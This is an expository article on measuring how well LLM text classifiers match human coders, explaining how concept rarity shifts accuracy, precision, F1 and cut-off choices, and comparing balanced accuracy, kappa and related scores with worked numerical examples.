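# Measuring how well an LLM text classifier matches human labels when concepts are rare

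## The task, the confusion matrix and the four scores

Text classification means sorting documents into categories. Social scientists have long paid research assistants to read news reports, speeches or social media posts and record whether each one, for example, describes a protest or attacks an opposing party. Many researchers now use a large language model (LLM) instead, a program trained on a large body of text that replies to written instructions. They then compare its answers with the labels that people gave to some of the same documents. This comparison produces several scores, and an LLM can do well on one and badly on another. For example, it can agree with human coders on more than nine documents in ten and still be wrong about most of the documents it places in a category.

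### From documents to labels

A project starts with a collection of documents and one or more concepts, which are yes-or-no properties of a document, such as whether an article reports a protest. The codebook, a set of written instructions, defines what counts as a yes for each concept. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, rewrote three political science codebooks into one format that both people and LLMs can read. Each entry has a label, a definition of about a sentence, clarifications of what the concept includes and excludes, and sometimes examples of both. An entry can contain rules that its label doesn't suggest. In their example, from a dataset on political violence in Pakistan, a riot is a violent clash between sizeable groups or a crowd that turns violent. Neither side can be a state force, so students fighting the police are labeled "violent political demonstration".

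The prompt joins a line of instruction, the codebook entries, the document and a reminder of the answer format. Halterman and Keith put the whole codebook into the prompt and asked for the single best label. In preliminary trials, they also showed the LLM one entry at a time and asked whether the document fit it. This didn't improve accuracy, and they suspected that an LLM needs to see neighbouring entries to draw the boundaries between them. An LLM that sees only the entry for assassination might apply it to a drone strike, although the codebook has a separate category for drone assassinations. If the prompt asks yes-or-no questions, each entry therefore needs to state its exclusions.

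The correct label depends on the codebook. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four real definitions of "protest". Under the rules of ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence and protest, a protest must have at least three participants and happen in person, and it no longer counts if the protesters turn violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, sets no minimum size and includes both online and violent protests. A sentence about angry youths smashing shop windows can therefore count as a protest under one codebook but not another, and neither label is more accurate. An LLM given only the word "protest" will still return a plausible label, while a human coder would probably ask whether strikes count.

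Researchers often don't publish their codebooks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicates earlier political science studies, most of which had not released one, so the researchers had to build a codebook for each study from its published article. GPT-5.5 drafted the entries, and the researchers checked every one against the article.

Then come the human labels. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, describe a procedure that many projects now follow in some version:

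1. Write the codebook, ideally in the exact words that the human coders received.
2. Have the LLM label a random subset that people have already labelled (250 documents in their case), and compute the scores.
3. Read the errors, and revise the prompt.
4. Have the LLM label a fresh set of human-labelled documents (1,000 in their case), and report the scores on those.

The fresh set matters because a prompt revised against 250 documents may fit quirks specific to them. The validation sample is the set of documents that people label to check the LLM. It is usually a small part of the collection because human reading is the expensive part. Pangakis and Wolken had GPT-4, then the strongest LLM available, label more than 75,000 texts for under $500. In the later of their two papers, Halterman and Keith imagine a sensible analyst who spends two weeks on the codebook, one day labelling a random sample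 by hand, and ten dollars running the entire news collection through the LLM.

All the scores below use the human label as the reference label, the answer the LLM should have given. Human coders make mistakes too, but Pangakis and Wolken treated the human labels as the truth because the original studies had used several annotators or an expert and had passed peer review.

### Many concepts, most of them absent

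Most studies test more than one concept. The three codebooks in *Codebook LLMs* have 8, 12 and 142 classes. Pangakis and Wolken split every codebook with more than two categories into separate yes-or-no tasks, so they could run the same procedure on each task and see which concepts failed. They ended up with 27 tasks from 11 datasets. They chose this range deliberately, because earlier evaluations had mostly tested a few tasks on public benchmarks. An LLM may have seen those benchmarks during training, so good results could come from memorization. Pangakis and Wolken instead took their data from password-protected archives or directly from authors.

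When a codebook has many concepts, the correct answer for most document-concept pairs is no. If each document belongs to exactly one of 142 classes, the average class holds 1/142 of the documents, about 0.7%. If documents can express several concepts, the average prevalence (the share of documents that truly express a concept) equals the average number of concepts per document divided by the number of concepts in the codebook. In an extreme case, *MATCH* (Raimondi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tagged more than two million scientific articles from a list of 113,892 concepts, with a median of five concepts per article. For an article with five, the correct answer is no for all but about one concept in 23,000.

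A single concept can be just as rare when the collection is broad. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (Wankmüller, 2022) notes that newspapers and online platforms cover many subjects, while a social scientist usually wants only one, such as electoral violence among all tweets. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, an older paper on newswire stories, calls a class that holds one text in 1,000 "not atypical".

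Concepts tend to be rare, but some are common. In Pangakis and Wolken's 27 tasks, prevalence ranged from 0.04% to 70.7%, with a median of 24.5%. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) uses a collection of statements about European Council summits in which 60.5% belong to a single class, "Descriptive". Prevalence also depends on how the researcher gathered the documents. With the same codebook, a newspaper archive filtered by keyword will contain a far higher share of positives than the whole archive.

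### The confusion matrix

The LLM and a person each label every document yes or no for each concept, so there are four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a document that both mark yes, and a true negative (TN) is one that both mark no. A false positive (FP) is a document that only the LLM marks yes, and a false negative (FN) is one that only the person marks yes. The confusion matrix is the table that counts these four outcomes.

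Suppose people labelled 1,000 social media posts for the concept "advocates for a cause" and marked 50 of them yes. The LLM marks 40 of those 50 yes, along with 48 posts that people marked no.

| | Reference label: yes | Reference label: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM: yes | 40 (TP) | 48 (FP) | 88 |
| LLM: no | 10 (FN) | 902 (TN) | 912 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Every basic score is a fraction calculated from these cells. Papers most often report four: accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Specificity and prevalence help explain how those four behave.

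| Quantity | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all documents | 50 / 1,000 = 0.05 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all documents | 942 / 1,000 = 0.942 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 40 / 88 = 0.455 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 40 / 50 = 0.80 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 902 / 950 = 0.949 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.58 |

Accuracy is the share of all documents on which the two labels agree. Here it is 0.942, which looks excellent, but 902 of the 942 agreements are posts that neither the human coders nor the LLM labeled as advocacy. An LLM that answered no to every post would agree with the human coders on 950 posts and score 0.95, slightly better than the LLM that found 40 of the 50 positives. Wankmüller rejects accuracy for rare concepts for this reason.

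Precision and recall both start from the number of documents that the LLM correctly flagged. Precision divides it by all the documents that the LLM flagged, so it describes the set a researcher would read. Here, more than half the posts in that set are false alarms. Recall, also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, divides it by all the documents that people marked yes, which gives the share of them that the LLM caught. Specificity is the share of negative posts that the LLM left unflagged, here 949 of every 1,000. One minus specificity is the false positive rate, here about 5%. Because that rate applies to 950 negative posts, it produces 48 false alarms, more than the 40 correct finds.

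Raising recall usually lowers precision. A lenient prompt catches more of the true cases and lets in more false ones, and a strict prompt does the reverse. Which error is worse depends on how the flagged documents will be used. Wankmüller ranks recall slightly higher for researchers who first retrieve the relevant documents from a large collection and then analyse only those. They can discard false alarms later but will never see the misses, and if the missed documents differ systematically from the relevant ones they found, the analysis is biased. In the example, reading the 88 flagged posts and discarding the 48 false alarms would raise precision to 1 and leave recall at 0.80. Finding the 10 missed posts would require reading the other 912.

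F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. In the example, the ordinary average of 0.455 and 0.80 is 0.63, while F1 is 0.58. The gap grows as precision and recall move further apart. An LLM that flagged all 1,000 posts would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05, for an ordinary average of 0.53 and an F1 of 0.095. F1 is a much fairer score here because the LLM hasn't separated any posts from the rest. The formula for F1 simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), or 80/138 in the example. It leaves out true negatives, so the 902 in the example raise accuracy but don't affect F1.

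The equal weighting of precision and recall is a choice. The general form is

F_ω = (ω² + 1) × precision × recall / (ω² × precision + recall),

where ω above 1 favours recall and ω below 1 favours precision. With ω = 2 the example scores 0.69. Wankmüller, for all her preference for recall, reports F1, because it is the measure that nearly everybody else reports.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, so it doesn't show which of the two is low. Tai and Li had the open-weight LLM Llama-3.3-70B sort news reports from Pakistan into twelve event types. For government attacks on civilians, its precision was 0.85 and its recall 0.46, for an F1 of 0.597. It raised few false alarms but missed more than half of the real cases. The advocacy example has nearly the same F1 but the opposite problem. Tai and Li therefore look at precision minus recall for each class. A clearly positive difference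 means that the LLM uses the class too rarely, and a clearly negative one means that it uses the class too freely.

The scores also carry over from yes-or-no questions to codebooks with many classes, as in their setting. The confusion matrix then has one row for each reference class and one column for each predicted class, and the cells off the diagonal show which classes the LLM mixes up. To score a single class, a researcher treats every other class as a no, which gives the two-by-two table above.

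Precision is undefined (zero divided by zero) if the LLM flags nothing, and recall is undefined for the same reason if the validation sample contains no positives. Samples without positives are a practical concern, since a concept with a prevalence of 0.04% appears on average less than once in 1,000 documents.

### From a scale to a label

Instead of answering yes or no, the LLM can answer on a scale, and then somebody has to choose the cut-off for yes. Lam, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Induction*, built a tool called LLooM, in which an LLM proposes concepts for a collection of documents and then labels the documents with them. Each concept comes with a question, such as "Does the text example advocate for a cause or issue?", and the LLM picks one of five answers from "Strongly agree" to "Strongly disagree". They chose this format partly because earlier work had found that LLMs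 are poor at stating their confidence as a number between 0 and 1. LLooM converts the five answers into scores from 0 to 1, then turns each score into a label using a cut-off that users can move. Lam and colleagues set it at the top, so that only "Strongly agree" counted as yes.

Moving the cut-off changes the confusion matrix even if the LLM stays the same. Suppose the 88 flagged posts in the example were the "Strongly agree" answers, and the LLM answered "Agree" for another 30, of which 5 were truly advocacy. Counting "Agree" as a yes would raise recall from 0.80 to 0.90 but lower precision from 0.455 to 0.38, accuracy to 0.922 and F1 to 0.54. An LLM's recall on a concept therefore always depends on the prompt and the cut-off, and a paper that omits the cut-off describes the measurement incompletely.

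Lam and colleagues compared LLooM's labels with human ones and found a mean accuracy of 0.91 and a mean F1 of 0.59. How much of that gap comes from bad labelling, and how much from the rarity of the concepts?

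## How prevalence moves accuracy, precision and F1

Part of the gap between 0.91 and 0.59 in Lam and colleagues' results comes from how the metrics are calculated. Accuracy, precision and F1 change with the share of positive documents in a collection (the prevalence), even when the LLM labels positive and negative documents as well as before. Holding recall and specificity fixed while varying only the prevalence shows how much the three metrics change.

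Recall is calculated only from the positive documents and specificity only from the negative ones, so adding 10,000 similar negatives changes neither. The added negatives can change accuracy, precision and F1, which depend on both kinds of document.

### The scores as functions of prevalence

Let p stand for prevalence, r for recall and s for specificity. A share p of the documents is positive and the LLM catches a share r of those, so true positives make up p × r of the whole collection. By the same reasoning misses make up p × (1 − r), false alarms (1 − p) × (1 − s), and true negatives (1 − p) × s. Putting these into the definitions gives:

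Accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × s

Precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − s))

F1 = 2 × p × r / (p × (1 + r) + (1 − p) × (1 − s))

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) derives the precision formula from Bayes' theorem, and *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives an equivalent formula for F1.

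Suppose we run a classifier, meaning an LLM with a particular prompt and cut-off, on four collections of 10,000 documents that differ only in prevalence. Its recall is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.95, almost exactly the rates in the advocacy example.

| Prevalence | True positives | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 0.875 | 0.94 | 0.865 |
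| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 400 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 400 | 100 | 475 | 0.943 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 495 | 0.949 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

Accuracy rises slightly as positives become rarer. It is a weighted average of recall (0.80) and specificity (0.95), with prevalence as the weight on recall, so it rises from 0.875 at 50% prevalence towards 0.95. It rises only because this classifier does better on negatives than on positives. If the two rates were swapped, accuracy would fall from 0.875 towards 0.80.

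Precision falls sharply because true positives drop from 4,000 to 80, while false alarms almost double, since there are nearly twice as many negatives to get wrong. The calculation is easier in odds. The ratio of true to false positives among the flagged documents equals the ratio of positives to negatives in the collection multiplied by r / (1 − s), which is 16 for this classifier. At 50% prevalence, the ratio of true to false positives is 16 to 1. At 1% it is 16 to 99, so about six of every seven flagged documents are false alarms. Getting precision back to 0.80 at 1% prevalence with the same recall would require a specificity of 0.998.

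*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) shows that precision falls towards zero as prevalence does, if the true positive rate and a false positive rate above zero both stay fixed. Brabec and colleagues plot a hypothetical classifier that catches 60% of positives and wrongly flags one negative in 1,000. Its precision is 0.86 when 1% of documents are positive and 0.06 when one in 10,000 is.

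F1 combines recall, which stays at 0.80, with precision, which changes with prevalence. At 20% prevalence, precision is also 0.80, so F1 is 0.80. As prevalence drops below that, precision falls and F1 falls with it, to 0.24, while accuracy rises by three percentage points.

Prevalence can even change which of two classifiers looks better. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two LLM judges (LLMs that grade the output of other systems) on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which violate a safety rule. Judge A has a recall of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and Judge B has 0.57 and 0.92. Judge B has the higher F1, 0.47 to 0.45. With the same recall and specificity at a prevalence of 20%, Judge A would have the higher F1, 0.64 to 0.60. The two scores are equal at a prevalence of about 11.5%. Brabec and colleagues warn that a researcher could exploit this by picking a prevalence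 at which a favoured method has the higher F1, and they recommend plotting F1 against prevalence instead of reporting a single number.

A simpler way to compare concepts is to recalculate every class's precision at one standard ratio of positives to negatives. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) describes an earlier proposal to do this. At a standard of 50% positives, the classifier above would have a precision of 0.94 in all four rows. That number is a fair measure of the classifier's skill, but a poor guide to what someone reading the flagged documents in the last collection would find.

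### The same errors, fewer true positives

The other form of F1, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), shows where the loss comes from. The last two terms add up to the total number of errors, so

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + errors).

The same number of errors lowers F1 more when there are fewer true positives. If a classifier makes 100 errors on 10,000 documents, its F1 is 0.99 with 4,000 true positives and 0.62 with 80. Its accuracy is 99% in both cases.

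This identity also limits how far apart accuracy and F1 can be. At an accuracy of 0.91 and a prevalence of 15%, the LLM mislabels 9% of documents. If every error is a miss, true positives make up only 6% of documents, and F1 is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.09) = 0.57. If every error is a false alarm, true positives make up the full 15%, and F1 is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.09) = 0.77. Any mix of misses and false alarms gives an F1 between those two values. At a prevalence of 5%, the same accuracy allows any F1 from 0 to 0.53, and at 1%, F1 can't exceed 0.18.

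Accuracy and F1 can also be used to work back to a range of possible prevalences. Suppose a single concept had both of LLooM's scores, an accuracy of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.59. True positives would then make up about 6.5% of documents, and the prevalence would have to lie between 6.5% (no misses) and 15.5% (no false alarms). At a prevalence of 10%, recall would be 0.65 and specificity 0.94. With the same recall and specificity, a collection that was half positive would give an accuracy of 0.79 and an F1 of 0.76. In this example, the concept's rarity produces nearly all of the gap between the two scores, but the labelling is also imperfect, since neither score reaches 0.8 on the balanced collection. LLooM's figures are averages over many concepts, and averages don't obey the identity exactly, so this is an illustration rather than an estimate of its recall.

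Real data can show the same pattern with the prevalence held constant. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) tested several methods on a dataset with very few positives, and all of them exceeded 91% accuracy. The LLM Gemma 7B had an accuracy of 94.0% and an F1 of 57.1, while Mistral 7B had 97.3% and 83.8. The identity implies that Gemma's true positives were about 4% of all documents and Mistral's about 7%. Both models labelled the same texts, so Gemma must have missed at least 40% of the positives. Gemma's F1 was about 27 points lower because its labelling was worse, but its accuracy was only about 3 points lower.

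### What a classifier scores by doing nothing

Two rules that ignore the documents give baselines for these scores. If p is the prevalence of the concept, labeling every document negative gives an accuracy of 1 − p. Labeling every document positive gives a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p).

| Prevalence | Accuracy of the classifier | Accuracy of "always no" | F1 of the classifier | F1 of "always yes" |
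|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.865 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.943 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.095 |
| 1% | 0.949 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The classifier's accuracy rises from row to row, but the accuracy of "always no" rises faster and overtakes it. A classifier is more accurate than "always no" only if it has more true positives than false alarms, which means a precision above one half. This classifier reaches that precision only when prevalence is above 5.9%.

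On F1 the comparison goes the other way. An F1 of 0.24 at a prevalence of 1% looks poor, but it is twelve times what "always yes" would get. An F1 of 0.67 at 50% looks respectable, but "always yes" gets the same score. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that "always yes" is also the best that guessing can do. If a classifier flags c documents at random from a collection with a positives and prevalence p, it will on average catch p × c of the positives, for an F1 of 2pc / (a + c). Raising c increases the numerator proportionally and the denominator by a smaller proportion, so F1 keeps rising until every document is flagged.

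An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the F1 of a classifier that always answers yes for comparison. Prevalence in Pangakis and Wolken's 27 tasks ranged from 0.04% to 70.7%, so this baseline ranged from 0.0008 to 0.83. An F1 of 0.80 would be below the baseline on their most common concept but remarkable on their rarest. In Tai and Li's summit statements, the class "Descriptive" covers 60.5% of the documents, so its baseline is 0.75.

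These differences in the F1 floor also distort averages across labels. Lipton and colleagues consider two labels, one with a prevalence of 50% and one with 10%, and a classifier with no information about either. Its F1 is 0.67 on the first and 0.18 on the second, for a mean of 0.42. Perfect performance on the rare label would raise the mean to 0.84, compared with 0.59 for the common label, because the rare label's F1 starts further below 1.

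### Choosing the cut-off

So far the classifier's recall and specificity have been fixed. If the LLM gives every document a probability of expressing the concept and the researcher flags those above a cut-off, the researcher can trade recall for specificity, or the reverse, by moving the cut-off. Lowering it usually reduces precision, because the newly flagged documents are less likely to be positive than those already flagged.

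A classifier's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the documents given a probability of 0.3 are positive. With calibrated probabilities, a cut-off of 0.5 gives the highest accuracy, because flagging a document raises expected accuracy only if the document is more likely positive than not. The best cut-off for F1 is lower. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with calibrated probabilities, it equals half of the highest F1 that any cut-off can reach.

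F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and its denominator equals the number of flagged documents plus the number of positive documents. Flagging one more document, with probability q of being positive, adds 2q to the numerator on average and exactly 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 if 2q is larger than the current F1. If documents are flagged in descending order of q, F1 therefore keeps rising until q falls to half of F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the best cut-off is never above 0.5. If the best attainable F1 is 0.58, the cut-off is 0.29, and the rule also flags documents with q between 0.29 and 0.5, which are more likely negative than positive.

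The argument depends only on the share of true positives within each answer category, which a labelled sample can provide, so it holds even though LLMs are poor at stating probabilities. In the advocacy example, 5 of the 30 "Agree" posts were truly advocacy, a share of 0.17. Counting these posts as a yes lowered F1 because 0.17 is below 0.29, half of the F1 without them. If 10 of the 30 had been advocacy, counting them as a yes would have raised F1.

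The best attainable F1 depends on the whole collection, so whether to flag a document depends on the other documents in it. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a document with a 0.1 probability of being positive. If no other document has a higher probability, the F1-optimal rule flags it. If it is among many documents at 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the cut-off is about 1/3, so the rule does not flag it. A cut-off chosen on a keyword-filtered archive is therefore unlikely to be right for the full archive, where prevalence and the best F1 are both lower.

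Poorly chosen cut-offs can also produce false findings. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) trained classifiers on patient records from one population and tested them on another in which more people had the disease. With every cut-off fixed at 0.5, a method that used an LLM's medical knowledge seemed to improve F1 on diabetes by 0.089, and the confidence interval was well above zero. The improvement vanished once the baseline's cut-off was also chosen on the original population, because at 0.5 the baseline had been flagging too few people.

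When a classifier's scores carry no information about a concept, flagging everything maximises F1. Lipton and colleagues found this when they tagged biomedical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms, setting each term's cut-off to maximise the average F1 over terms. Their system tagged 980 articles, more than a third of the test set, with "Platypus". The best F1 for that term was 0.0005, so its cut-off was only 0.0002. The average F1 hid the problem because the system did well on other terms, such as "Humans", for which the best F1 was 0.92.

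F1 is also the wrong target for a researcher who wants to count how often a concept appears. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) compared three ways of setting cut-offs for a classifier that finds mentions of values in text. A cut-off of 0.5 gave 39% fewer mentions than the human labels, and a cut-off tuned for average F1 gave 28% too many. Setting each cut-off so that the share of flagged documents matched the share of positives in a labelled sample brought the total within 1% of the human total.

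Finally, tuning on a small sample can pick a bad cut-off by chance. Lipton and colleagues show this for a classifier whose scores are uninformative. If the top-scoring document in the tuning sample is positive, flagging only that document gives a higher F1 than flagging everything, as long as the sample has fewer than about (1 − p) / p² documents, where p is the prevalence. That limit is 380 documents at 5% prevalence and 9,900 at 1%.

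### When recall and specificity move too

All the numbers in the tables rest on the assumption that recall and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. Brabec and colleagues build this assumption into their model, and Collot and colleagues write that the two rates "remain stable across datasets with different class ratios". *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explicitly assumes that the judge's errors depend only on the true label, and notes that corrections based on this assumption can fail when it is false.

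The assumption holds if the two collections differ only in how many positives they have. Deleting four-fifths of the positive documents at random, for example, leaves the rest as easy or hard to classify as before. Real collections seldom differ only in this way. Recall is an average over all the positives, some obvious and some not, so it changes when the mix changes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) formalises this for LLM judges by giving every item its own recall or specificity and treating the usual figures as averages over one particular population.

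Suppose the classifier in the tables catches 95% of posts that advocate openly for a cause and 50% of posts that do so through hints. Its recall is 0.80 in a collection where two-thirds of the positives are open, but 0.65 in one where only a third are, even though the LLM treats each kind of post the same way in both. Specificity also depends on the mix of negatives. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 10% of near misses, such as a news item about somebody else's campaign, and no unrelated posts. If half of the negatives are near misses, specificity is 0.95. If a tenth are, it is 0.99.

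A keyword-filtered archive probably has a higher share of both open advocacy and near misses than the full archive. If the classifier has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 on the filtered archive, the formula predicts a precision of 0.14 and an F1 of 0.24 for the full archive at 1% prevalence. If recall there is really 0.65 and specificity 0.99, precision is 0.40 and F1 is 0.49. The formula would instead overestimate precision and F1 if the full archive kept the near misses and lost only the open cases. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) argues that F1 generally still falls with prevalence when recall drops and specificity rises, as in this example, where F1 falls from 0.80 at 20% prevalence to 0.49 at 1%, but the size of the fall depends on the documents.

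Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades as the "spectrum effect". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace it to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed that studies with too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent how a test performs in practice. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous quantity, such as blood sugar, which a test measures with some error. The test misclassifies people close to the cut-off, so its sensitivity, the medical name for recall, depends on how many of the sick are just past it. A pregnancy test would have higher sensitivity at an antenatal clinic, where most of the pregnant women are well into pregnancy, than in the general population.

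Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this by shifting everyone's blood sugar down to lower prevalence. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose, and each varied by about 30 percentage points over the range. The distribution of blood sugar also mattered. With 20% of people ill in both cases, sensitivity and specificity were 85% and 95% when blood sugar followed a single bell curve, and 98% and 99% when the sick and the healthy formed two separate groups. Their worked example shows how ignoring these effects can mislead. A study that compared hospital patients with people from another clinic reports 97% for both sensitivity and specificity, which implies that 78% of positive results are correct at a prevalence of 10%. A study of the general population reports 72% and 92% for the same test, which implies 50% at the same prevalence.

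Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses that found a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them. Pooled over all 23, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each additional point of prevalence. At that rate, a 40-point rise in prevalence would lower specificity by 4 to 20 points. For a rare concept, even 4 points can decide whether most of the flagged documents contain it.

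For LLMs, the evidence comes mainly from judges, whose task has the same form as coding documents. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one judge's error rate was 2.3% on a film catalogue, 7.5% on business listings and 21.8% on Amazon products. This is weak evidence because an overall error rate mixes recall and specificity, so a change in prevalence could account for part of the spread. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) avoids this problem by adding recall and specificity and subtracting 1, which gives 0 for guessing and 0.75 for the classifier in the tables. In that paper, Mistral Large graded two models' answers to the same biology questions and scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. On mathematics questions it scored 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could be due to chance.

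The closest match to the medical pattern is a software study, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), in which LLM judges decided whether patches written by 35 AI coding agents fixed real bugs. The reference labels were the results of the software's own tests. The judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from better agents, even after Li accounted for which tasks the agents had failed. So specificity was lowest where positives were most common, as in the simulations, perhaps because a strong agent's failures look more like successes. Li then used the judges' error rates on an older version of an agent to correct the comparison with its successor. The correction raised the comparison's average error from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

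## Balanced accuracy, kappa and other single scores

Often one LLM has higher recall and another has higher specificity, so researchers look for a single score to decide which is better. They usually choose F1, but it depends on prevalence, so statisticians, medical researchers and computer scientists have proposed alternatives. The table gives F1 and five of these alternatives for the classifier from the previous section, which has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient.

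| Prevalence | F1 | F2 | Macro-F1 | Kappa | MCC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.875 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 5% | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.875 |
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.875 |

Only balanced accuracy is the same in every row. The other five are all much lower at 1% than at 20%.

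### Weighted F and macro-F1

The weighted F score is easier to interpret in counts than in precision and recall. With β as the weight (the ω of the earlier formula),

F_β = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)

In F_β, a miss counts β² times as much as a false alarm. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, list 0.5, 1 and 2 as the common values of β, so a miss counts a quarter as much as a false alarm, the same, or four times as much. The argument for F_β is that researchers choose the weight openly instead of accepting F1's equal weights by default. At 1% prevalence, the classifier's F0.5 is 0.17 and its F2 is 0.41, both far below their values at 20% prevalence.

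Macro-F1 here is the average of two F1 scores for the same concept, the ordinary one and the one that results from counting "no" as the positive answer. (Papers also use the name for an average over many concepts.) Its advantage is that it is the same whether the concept is defined as "protest" or "not a protest", while ordinary F1 differs. For a rare concept, though, the second F1 is nearly always close to 1. At 5% prevalence the classifier's second F1 is 0.97, which raises the average to 0.78 even though its ordinary F1 is only 0.58. At 1% prevalence, an LLM that answered no to every document would have a macro-F1 of 0.50, so the classifier's 0.61 is only 0.11 higher. Micro-averaged F1 over the two answers equals accuracy.

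### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and specificity. Youden's J, which comes from a 1950 paper on rating diagnostic tests, is recall plus specificity minus 1. Fiedler used the same quantity for LLM judges. J equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so the two always rank classifiers in the same order. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

Collot and colleagues make the fullest case for these scores. They want a score that doesn't change with prevalence, that doesn't depend on which answer counts as positive, and that gives both answers equal weight. Their main argument comes from counting. Let x be the prevalence, TPR the recall and FPR the false positive rate. The share of documents that the LLM flags is

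flagged share = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x) = FPR + J × x

When prevalence rises by 10 points, the flagged share rises by only 10 × J points. The classifier in the table (J = 0.75) flags 8.75% of documents in a collection with 5% prevalence and 16.25% in one with 15% prevalence, so a true difference of 10 points appears as 7.5. A judge with a higher J preserves more of the true difference between two collections, or between the violation rates of two models.

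In the earlier case, with a prevalence of 8.3%, Judge B has the higher F1, accuracy (0.90 to 0.85) and macro-F1 (0.71 to 0.68). Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75), and Collot and colleagues call it the correct choice because its J is 0.61 against 0.49. In a second case, with a prevalence of 20%, Judge B has a recall of 0.20 and no false positives, while Judge A has a recall of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.975. Judge B has the higher accuracy (0.84 to 0.83), and Judge A has slightly higher balanced accuracy.

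They then simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models whose true violation rates were between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one that ordered the most pairs of models correctly by the share of outputs it flagged. Separately, each judge labelled a reference set, and the simulation used the results to select a judge by each score.

| Score used to pick the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
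|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Five models form ten pairs, so a loss of 0.094 means that roughly one more pair is in the wrong order. Balanced accuracy also had the smallest loss when they varied the reference set's size and its prevalence, which went down to between 0.5% and 5%. The benefit of more reference labels levelled off at 1,000 to 2,000 labels.

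### How far the case for balanced accuracy holds

Because J gives the two classes equal weight, it penalizes a single miss much more than a single false alarm when positives are rare. With P positive documents and N negative ones, J = 1 − FN/P − FP/N, so one miss lowers J as much as N/P false alarms. That is 11 false alarms at a prevalence of 8.3% and 99 at 1%. Suppose a more lenient prompt moved the classifier's recall from 0.80 to 0.85 and its specificity from 0.95 to 0.91. In a collection of 10,000 documents with 100 positives, it would find 5 more positives and raise 396 more false alarms. Balanced accuracy would rise from 0.875 to 0.88, but F1 would fall from 0.24 to 0.16, because at an F1 of 0.24 each additional positive found offsets only about seven false alarms.

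Those 396 false alarms matter to anyone who has to read every flagged document. In Collot and colleagues' first case, a reader would go through 196 responses to find Judge A's 63 violations, and 116 to find Judge B's 47. A team looking for safety failures would accept 64 more false alarms to find 16 more violations, but a researcher with one assistant might not. Collot and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that a judge with higher balanced accuracy can have lower precision, and that this matters for some uses.

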